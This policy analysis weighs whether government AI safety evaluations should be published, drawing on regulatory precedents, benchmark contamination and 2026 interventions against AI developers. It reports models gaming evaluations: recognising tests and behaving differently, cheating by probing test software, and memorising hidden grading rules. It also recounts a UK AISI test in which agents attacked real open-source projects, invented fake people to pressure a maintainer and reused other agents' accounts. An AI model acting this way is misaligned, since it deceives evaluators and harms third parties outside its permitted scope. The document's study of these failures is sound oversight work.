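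Publishing the bank orders had more drastic effects. Banks under a published order improved their capital ratios, a measure of their cushion against losses, by 1% relative to other banks. But they were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks under a secret order, and failed nearly nine months sooner, partly because depositors withdrew their money. Bankers had predicted this. When a regulator proposed publication in 1985, only 57 of the 768 comments it received were in favour. Their fear of bank runs was reasonable, although some of these banks would probably have failed anyway, and a bank that cannot recover can do less damage if it closes early.

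The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a more direct test of whether companies follow private advice. It must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and its staff meet companies before they apply to tell them what evidence they will need. If an application is too incomplete to review, the agency sends a letter refusing it and explaining why. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, read all 103 letters that the agency sent in response to 98 applications between 2008 and 2017. In 27 of them, reviewers noted that the company hadn't followed earlier advice or dealt with an issue they had raised. The advice was most often about how to design a clinical trial.

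These 98 applications were only 4% of the total, and the FDA had refused all of them, so they don't show how often companies ignore advice in general. Most companies probably follow it, and the outcomes after the refusals show why they have to. By July 2019, companies had resubmitted 53 of the applications, and the FDA had approved 38 of those. In four other cases, the company insisted on a full review without fixing the problems first, and the FDA approved none of them.

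Some drug companies ignored private advice even from an agency that could keep their product off the market. CAISI and UK AISI can't keep an AI model off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have described selected flaws that they fixed, but readers can't tell from those accounts how often the companies left a problem unfixed.

### How companies describe private criticism

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For many years the agency usually couldn't publish these letters while the drug was unapproved. Investors and patients had to rely on the company's account, much as AI customers now rely mostly on system cards and company blog posts. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, had to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons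 Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

Lurie and colleagues worked at the FDA and could read the confidential letters. In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, they compared 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 nothing in the press release matched the letter. Altogether, the press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA had given, or 14%. They mentioned the call for a new clinical trial in 19 of the 32 cases where the FDA had made one.

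Karst and Torrente, two lawyers who write about FDA regulation, object in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015) that these figures lack context. The 61 letters contained about 11 reasons each, and the study doesn't identify which reasons would have mattered to investors. A company needn't announce every complaint about paperwork. Karst and Torrente also describe the study as advocacy by an agency that had wanted to publish the letters for years and was tired of staying silent while companies criticised it.

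Their point about context weakens the 14% figure a good deal. It does less to explain why companies made no matching statement about 13 of the letters in which the regulator asked for a new trial. A new trial can add years to a drug's development, and a patient waiting for the drug would want to know about the delay even if the news was too minor to affect a large company's share price.

Chahal and colleagues found even less disclosure of the refuse-to-file letters. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of the 103 letters and mentioned 35 of the 644 reasons in them. No company published a full letter, although every company was free to. Chahal and colleagues counted even a partial or general mention as disclosure, so these figures probably overstate how much companies disclosed. But the researchers also worked for the FDA and counted all reasons equally, so Karst and Torrente's objection applies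 here too.

Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed a third of their letters, while private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors, seems to explain part of the difference. If the leading AI developers go ahead with the public offerings they were reportedly preparing, they may become more careful about what they leave out. But securities law would protect their investors, and a fault can endanger users without being large enough to matter to investors.

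### The FDA starts publishing its letters

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 complete response letters, which it had already published elsewhere. The more significant change came on 4 September, when it released 89 letters about drugs it hadn't approved (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*). The FDA promised to publish future letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details removed but the company's name left in.

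Companies may have become more open as a result. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, industry analysts say that companies now give more detail about rejections in their own announcements. Readers can compare those announcements with the letters, which would explain the change. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to drug companies, warns that shareholders could cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit. But the analysts are giving their impressions, and repeating Lurie's comparison with letters from after September 2025 would provide much better evidence.

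In April 2026 the FDA stopped publishing new letters after an anonymous company petitioned against the practice. The company complained that it had too little say before publication and that the FDA had failed to remove some confidential information from earlier letters, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). The agency resumed on 10 July with 14 more letters and planned to propose a formal rule in October, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company that analyses the letters.

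Bad redaction would be a more serious problem with AI than with drugs. A drug company may lose money to a competitor if a redaction error reveals a manufacturing secret. If an official forgot to remove a working jailbreak, strangers could use it within minutes, and taking the document down later wouldn't help much. Developers would therefore have a good case for checking a government report before publication, but if they could also block it, the public would learn little more than what they wanted to share.

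Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told an industry meeting in June 2026 that publishing the letters broke the FDA's own regulations and could hinder its discussions with companies, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*. Karst and Torrente had warned in 2015 that the agency would next ask to publish the minutes of its meetings. The concern about discussions is fair for exchanges before a decision, since the Federal Reserve evidence suggests that publication makes them less frank. It is less convincing for the letter itself, which the FDA writes after it has decided.

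Companies also disagree with the agency about who benefits. The FDA says published letters help other developers avoid common mistakes, and one expert quoted in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) calls failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge". Karst and Torrente reply that competitors would use the letters to gain an advantage. Both are probably right, but the public has more to gain when AI developers learn from each other's faults than when drug companies do. If one developer learns how testers got past another's safety classifier, it can test its own classifier against the same method before an attacker tries it.

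### Arrangements that keep some feedback private

Some regulators have kept part of their feedback secret for decades, for different reasons. American bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank generally may not reveal its own rating. The 1989 law did not change this. It made public only the formal orders issued at the end of the process, so we can't use the study of those orders to predict what would happen if examiners had to publish everything they wrote. The study does show that regulators can publish their final decisions while keeping examinations confidential.

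Aviation relies more on voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database, so pilots can learn from each other's errors without knowing who made them. The FAA generally agrees not to use a report to punish the person who sent it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The system is based on the assumption that many people would otherwise keep quiet, which is plausible, but the system's existence doesn't prove it.

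The rules for auditors use secrecy as a reward for fixing problems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a board to inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality-control system private for 12 months, and permanently if the firm corrects the problem to the board's satisfaction in that time. Otherwise, the board can publish them.

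This gives a firm a strong reason to act, because a private warning has more force when both sides know that publication will follow if nothing happens. The drawback is that clients and investors may never learn about a weakness that affected a year of audits. For AI, the equivalent would be a flaw that exposed users' accounts for months before the developer repaired it. Those users would still need to check for damage, but a rule that kept repaired flaws secret permanently would prevent them from finding out.

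### How far the evidence applies to AI

None of these cases closely resembles American or British testing of AI models, where developers can refuse to take part, there are only a few leading developers, and a detailed finding may help an attacker.

| Kind of feedback | Can the recipient avoid it? | How many recipients are there? | What harm could publication do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC comment letters | Not while its shares are listed | Thousands of companies | The share price may fall |
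| Bank enforcement orders | No | Thousands of banks | Depositors may withdraw their money |
| FDA letters | Not if it wants to sell the drug in the United States | Many companies | Competitors may learn trade secrets |
| Audit inspections | Not if it audits listed companies | Many firms, with four dominant ones | Clients may leave |
| Aviation safety reports | Yes, since reporting is voluntary | A very large number of people | People may stop reporting if readers can identify them |
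| CAISI and UK AISI tests | Usually | A handful of leading developers | Attackers may exploit the finding, and developers may withdraw |

The studies of companies and banks can't settle whether AI developers would stop cooperating, because a listed company or a bank couldn't easily escape its regulator. Drug companies kept applying to the European Medicines Agency even though it published its reasons, but they had to if they wanted to sell in Europe. The European Union's AI Office now has similar leverage, but CAISI and UK AISI don't.

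There is little direct evidence from AI, and it is inconclusive. After UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, OpenAI still gave the institute early access to GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 without explaining why. A refusal would be easier to interpret if developers had to say publicly when they decline a test and why.

Aviation is the closest precedent for voluntary cooperation, but its main protection, anonymity, would be hard to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others. If CAISI described a flaw in a leading American agent that operates a computer, most people in the industry could guess which company made it. Officials could combine several years of findings, or describe a type of flaw without the details, as UK AISI has done with its lessons on monitoring, but a customer choosing between two products needs to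 know which one has the flaw.

The small number of developers also limits how much anyone could learn from trying publication. Duro and his co-authors could detect a 10% change because they had many reviews to compare. With five or six developers, each releasing a few major models a year, researchers might wait a long time to separate the effect of publication from other changes.

The risk of scaring customers away is a stronger reason for secrecy in banking than in AI. A public warning can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which can destroy a bank that might have survived. Customers who stop using an AI model don't make it less safe. The developer may lose revenue, and a mistaken report would be unfair to it, but officials can reduce the risk of mistakes by letting the developer respond before publication.

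Other regulators' experience offers almost no guidance on whether to publish dangerous details. An SEC letter about a company's accounts seldom contains information that a reader could use to attack anyone, and the FDA's redactions mostly protect commercial interests and privacy. The benefits that researchers found from publishing SEC letters are therefore a reason to tell the public that testers found a serious fault and whether the developer fixed it, but not a reason to publish the prompt that triggered it.

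The Federal Reserve study applies best to discussions among testers. A junior evaluator who thinks a strange result might be a serious flaw should be able to say so without worrying about looking foolish in five years. The study applies less well to conversations between testers and developers, who have conflicting interests and may both prefer to keep an embarrassing disagreement quiet.

The drug studies are the most useful for judging whether AI developers will report government findings honestly, because the incentives are so similar. In both industries, a company receives private criticism of a product it hopes to profit from, then writes the public summary itself. AI developers may well do better than drug companies did, since some publish long system cards and have disclosed flaws voluntarily. But FDA staff could count the drug companies' omissions because they had all the letters.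 For outsiders to get the same count for AI, they would need CAISI's and UK AISI's reports to developers, or an official with access to those reports would need permission to publish it.

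## Whether publication would spoil safety tests

Officials can ruin a safety test by publishing its questions, but they can usually publish its methods and results without much harm. Questions that appear online can end up in the text that developers collect to train models, and a model trained on the answers can score well by reproducing them. Developers can also deliberately tune a model to questions they know. Even without the questions, a detailed description of the test might help a model detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a real user.

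Testers keep the questions in held-out tests secret so that nobody can train a model on them. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tests.

### Questions that end up in training data

Recent measurements show that publication can badly damage a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have been through the main stage of training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Each model was given a few solved examples and a new question from a well-known test, then allowed to keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of this text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and in one case it copied a typo. DeepSeek's model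 reproduced 9%.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This correction is too harsh, because a model that has seen a problem may also be able to solve it. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to about 4% even though it solved all six problems that hadn't leaked. With so few unleaked problems, we can no longer use HumanEval to measure how well ERNIE writes programs.

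Tuning to a known test is harder to prove. Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, checks each answer against rules that the agent doesn't see while it works. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without giving the range of notes each voice may sing. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden check uses. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in its work on 14% of tasks, compared with 2% for Kimi K3. Some of these could be good guesses, since vocal ranges are fairly standard. But in an earlier experiment that the researchers repeated in part, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the testers edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as guesswork.

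OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes similar problems with a popular test made from 500 real software problems. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

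These tests were all public, so the figures give some idea of what would happen if officials published their questions, but they aren't evidence that publishing a score would do similar damage.

Officials could also retire old questions, publish them and write new ones, as exam boards do with past papers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) offers some evidence that fresh questions help. Researchers hid one answer option from each question and asked three leading models to fill it in, which is easier for a model that has memorised the question. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing ones. However, scores may not be comparable from one year's questions to the next.

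### Private feedback leaks questions too

Suppose officials give a model a 200-question test and it answers 100 correctly, a score of 50%. In their feedback, they show the developer 40 of the questions, picked at random. The model had answered 20 of these correctly. The developer trains the model on all 40, and it learns those answers and nothing else. On a retest, it gets all 40 right, plus the same 80 as before out of the other 160. Its score rises to 60% (120 out of 200) with no change in its ability.

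If a share *f* of the questions leaks and the model originally scored *p*, its score rises by *f* × (1 − *p*). Here, the rise is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. It is larger if officials report only questions the model got wrong. Leaking 40 of those would raise the score from 50% to 70%.

The margin of error on a 200-question test is about 7 points, so an outsider who saw a 10-point rise would probably take it for real progress. Officials could catch the problem by scoring the 160 unrevealed questions separately, since the model would still get 50% on those. (Marking the 40 leaked questions wrong, as in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, would give 40%, which is below the model's real ability.)

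The problem in this example would arise without publication, because the developer, the only company that can retrain the model, received the questions privately. Keeping them from the public is worthwhile because it stops other developers from training on them, but it doesn't protect the retest. It may even make the result more misleading, because the public sees only a better score and doesn't learn to distrust the test, as it would after a public leak.

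A developer might be able to get the test questions without feedback. Closed models usually run on the developer's own computers, so the company could record the questions unless its agreement with the testers rules this out. Testing in classified settings, which the May 2026 agreements with CAISI allow, could reduce this risk.

Officials need to keep giving developers specific examples, because developers need them to fix problems. If testers find a jailbreak, the developer should train the model to resist it. Testers shouldn't then use the same jailbreak to measure whether the safeguards have improved. They can instead keep two sets of questions or attacks, one to share with the developer and one for the final measurement.

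### Models that recognise a test

Many models can already tell a test from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three American companies beat that company's older models.

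Li and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, treat these figures as an upper limit because a model that can identify a test when asked might not do so unprompted. Their samples of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble a company's usual traffic.

Models rarely mention that they have noticed they are being tested. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor had identified 72% of tests and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A tester who looks only for remarks like "this seems to be a test" would miss most cases. Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

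Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

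By contrast, OpenAI researchers found that agents handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in similar real work (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). This was true of all six models they studied, and it is the opposite of what you would expect if the models were behaving well for the test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with true and false explanations moving them in opposite directions.

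These findings may fit together, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also described what the benchmark measured. If so, officials should worry less about revealing that a test exists than about revealing what a particular scenario checks. They could say they test whether agents stay within their permissions. But if they also described the fake message used to tempt the agent, a later model might learn the description in training and recognise the test.

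But keeping these details secret wouldn't make a test undetectable, since models seem to pick up many clues from the test itself. Sometimes a model recognises tests so often that the results are useless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Someone choosing a model needs that information to judge whether good behaviour in the test means much.

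### What secrecy does to a test

Even careful testers make mistakes, and secrecy leaves fewer people to find those mistakes. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them. Many of the faulty problems rejected correct answers. One required a specific function name that was missing from the instructions. Because of how the problems were selected, 59% is too high for the whole test, but the faulty problems found in the audit alone make up 16% of it.

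OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Errors can also make a test too easy. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises an earlier check of the SWE-bench tests in which about a third of successful fixes involved a solution already in the task's text or comments.

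A classified test probably has similar faults. In a test of dangerous abilities, a check that rejects correct answers would make the model look safer than it is, and outsiders would have no way to notice the error.

OpenAI's auditors needed the questions, the answers and the models' attempts, but publishing all of that would contaminate a test. The sensible compromise is for officials to show this material to a few independent experts who agree to keep the questions secret and to publish their opinion of the test.

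Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating a test, and results can depend heavily on how a test is run. In comments to the US government, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI cited a study in which changing only the format of the prompts altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points (Stanford HAI 2024). An official score is therefore difficult to interpret without the settings that produced it. Researchers can rerun the public parts of CAISI's tests on Chinese open-weight models, but not on an unreleased version of a closed American model, which the developer may never make available to them.

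Cheating by models is another reason to want checks. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute tested for cheating tried it some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the testing software for the answer. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has slipped through. That is reassuring, but readers cannot check it, and reviewers would mistake any cheating they missed for a real success.

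Political editing would be even harder to detect. If the White House office that reportedly oversees CAISI's staff cut a worrying paragraph from an evaluation, the public would have no original to compare with the final version, and might not see the final version either.

Officials could make edits to an evaluation report easier to catch without revealing the test. Before testing, they could publish a plan stating what result would count as serious. Once the evaluators finished their report, officials could publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but a congressional committee that later obtained the report could use the code to confirm that nobody had altered it. This wouldn't help if someone had pressured the evaluators before they wrote the report.

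### UK AISI reports its own failure

In August 2026 UK AISI published an unusually frank account of a test that went wrong. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. One of the agents in a cyber test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site for sharing software. UK AISI stopped all the related tests within an hour and disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

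The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a software project's maintainer to approve its code, which the maintainer refused to do. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

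Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the share of runs with unauthorised actions gives a better comparison. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). We can calculate these rates only because UK AISI published how many runs each model had. Even these rates need cautious interpretation, because agents that reuse each other's accounts aren't independent.

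UK AISI also described its own part in the failure. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and not told the agents to leave real people alone. No one had built live monitoring for the test. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within the intended limits. UK AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had been too slow to reconsider. But it found that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

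These details let outsiders argue about what the incident meant. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, was surprised that the institute had let the agents use the internet without restricting where they could go. Given that and the missing safeguards, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". On his reading, the incident is at least as much evidence of poor test design as of a dangerous model. If outsiders had heard only that Mythos 5 had attacked people, they would not have known that the test design might be at fault.

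UK AISI described the set-up and the agents' behaviour without publishing a solution to the task, so publication didn't ruin the test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Other testers could learn from the episode too. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had disclosed a similar case the week before. Nolan relays a report that a Meta model also broke into another company's system after Irregular set up a test incorrectly. After several companies described the same kind of error, anyone running cyber tests had good reason to check their own internet settings.

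The case is limited evidence for openness for two reasons. First, UK AISI had to tell GitHub and the people the agents had contacted, so it probably couldn't have kept the incident quiet for long. Officials wouldn't have to tell outsiders about a scoring error in a private test, and we don't know whether they would report one as readily. Second, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI four weeks later, though there is no evidence that the disclosure was the reason.

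### What officials can publish without the questions

A reader can judge most test results without seeing the test questions. The table lists what an official report would need to include and how officials could publish each item without weakening the test.

| What to publish | Why it matters | How to protect the test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Readers need to know which risk officials measured | Name the risk, but not what each scenario checks |
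| Sample size | A few attempts can give a misleading score | Give the number of tasks and attempts, which reveals no questions |
| Conditions | Internet access, tools and missing safeguards can change the result | Describe the set-up, but not the solution |
| Model version | The result may not apply to the product on sale | Give the exact version and date |
| Elicitation effort | Testers who don't try hard may underestimate the model | Give the time, number of attempts and computing budget, but not successful prompts |
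| Uncertainty | Readers might take a chance difference for a real one | Give a range around each score |
| Result | Readers need the finding itself and how often the model seemed to recognise the test | Give overall scores, but not answers to individual questions |

The uncertainty range around a score is easy to leave out, but it can change how we read the result. When Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, its long-run success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The two best models in the later Kimi K3 report succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, a difference too small to justify ranking one above the other.

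A test's purpose is the item most likely to cause trouble, given what Hsu and Arnesen found. Still, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows that officials can be fairly specific about it. The post explains that the test measured whether OpenAI's model would take unauthorised actions during a cyber exercise. UK AISI ran the test before the model's release, with cyber safeguards off and another AI model simulating the whole environment, and compared Astra with two earlier OpenAI models. Some of the behaviour the post describes, such as creating fake identities, might help a future model recognise the test, but reports of real incidents had already described much the same behaviour.

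Guidance on reporting evaluations mostly consists of recommendations, and much of it is for developers. In its 2024 draft on misuse risks, NIST asked developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Stanford HAI replied that this was too vague and that the guidance should list what to report, including how developers collected and processed the data, the prompts, the model's settings and any AI model they used to grade answers. A company that couldn't release everything could still release part, such as the code that turns questions into prompts. Stanford HAI also wanted developers to report how much their training data overlapped with the test.

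*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a recent paper, adds to that list by calling for routine reports on contamination and scores that account for it. OpenAI recommends putting passwords on published test files and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that help keep a test out of training data only if developers search for them and remove the test.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is already close to what Stanford HAI asked for, but the joint report on Kimi K3 fell short because it didn't name the American models used for comparison. Officials can still publish a score without saying how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, even though a low score may only reflect a lack of effort. This is because CAISI's draft on uplift is unfinished and UK AISI can choose what it releases.

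## Whether secrecy hides pressure and favouritism

In June 2026 US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Within two weeks they had also persuaded OpenAI to release its next model only to government-approved customers. The public learned of both interventions quickly, mostly from the companies and the press. The record shows a lot of pressure but doesn't show that officials favoured one company over another. Outsiders can't rule out favouritism, because officials haven't published the list of approved customers or the reasons for choosing them.

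### How a voluntary request can bind

A company can legally refuse a voluntary request, but it has to consider what else the government could do to it, even if no official has made a threat. The Commerce Department issues export licences, the Pentagon awards contracts, and the White House has a say in who gets a new model early. Suppose a few weeks' delay would cost a developer $50 million, and refusing to delay carries a 10% risk of a shutdown that would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $100 million, so the developer should agree even though it thinks a shutdown is unlikely.

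Anthropic had reason to take such risks seriously. Earlier in 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a couple of weeks before the June order the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls because a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the access without any such threat.

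### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. American officials and UK AISI had helped test its safeguards. Accounts differ on what the officials said after the testing. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release the model, while an administration official accused the company of releasing it knowing it could be jailbroken.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), he mentioned it on a call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. But a source in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a commercial motive is hard to see. Axios' *How Amazon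 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials, but doesn't name them. It would be worth knowing whether any of them compete with Anthropic.

According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. So the 90-minute deadline seems to come from the phone call, although Protect Democracy and a customer's lawsuit (described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*) attribute it to the written order. The difference matters because an export-control order has legal force, and a phone call from an official usually doesn't.

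Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to senior officials three times that day, arguing that the bypass was narrow and didn't unlock everything the safeguards were meant to block. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the company had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same.

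Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". It cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, a different reason from the one officials had discussed on the phone, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Dawn. A developer can patch a jailbreak, but it would address the risk of foreign military use mainly by checking its customers. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

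The government didn't publish the letter, so on 15 June Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, had to infer its likely legal basis from Anthropic's description, and found that basis at least plausible on its face. Bloomberg published the text the next day. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to restrict foreign nationals from all countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had issued three advisory opinions treating remote access to software as not an export. Publication exposed these weaknesses without revealing how to perform the jailbreak.

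On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. He mentioned that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but didn't elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. The public therefore doesn't know what Anthropic promised while its products were restricted.

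### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

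About 20 organisations got the model, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI didn't name them. Its executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but couldn't share details of how the White House decided (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The government lifted the limits by 8 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released the model the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported.

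OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But news of the request came 13 days after the order to Anthropic, when everyone in the industry already knew what had happened to a company that said no. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". Still, OpenAI may have agreed with officials about the risk, or it may have thought, roughly as it said publicly, that cooperating was the quickest way to a full release. An outsider would need the messages between OpenAI and officials to tell these motives apart.

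| Date in 2026 | What officials did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Told Anthropic by phone to take both models down | An Anthropic source told Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Ordered export controls in a letter | Anthropic announced the order that evening, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June |
| By 25 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | The press reported the request, and OpenAI confirmed it on 26 June |
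| 26 June | Let selected institutions use Mythos 5 | Semafor and Axios obtained the letter |
| 30 June | Withdrew the controls on Anthropic | Lutnick posted the decision on X |
| By 8 July | Lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 | A source told Axios |

The withdrawal of the controls on Anthropic is the only step in the table that an official seems to have announced first, and it was good news for the company.

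### Who gets early access

Early access gives trusted partners a commercial advantage as well as a security one. A bank can look for flaws in its software before attackers have a comparable tool. A security company can use the model to find flaws its rivals would miss, and sell that service before they get access. The head start for GPT-5.6 was 13 days. That isn't long, but leading developers release new models every few months or even weeks, so a company that always got early access would nearly always be ahead.

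Protect Democracy points out that a partner's clients can't tell whether the partner has privileged access, and that independent software developers have no obvious way to apply. Foreign customers may be even worse off. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

The list also gives officials some power over the partners. Lutnick reserved the right to change who could use Mythos 5 "at any time". A company that had built the model into its work would have reason not to annoy him, even if it had never developed an AI model or received a request from the government.

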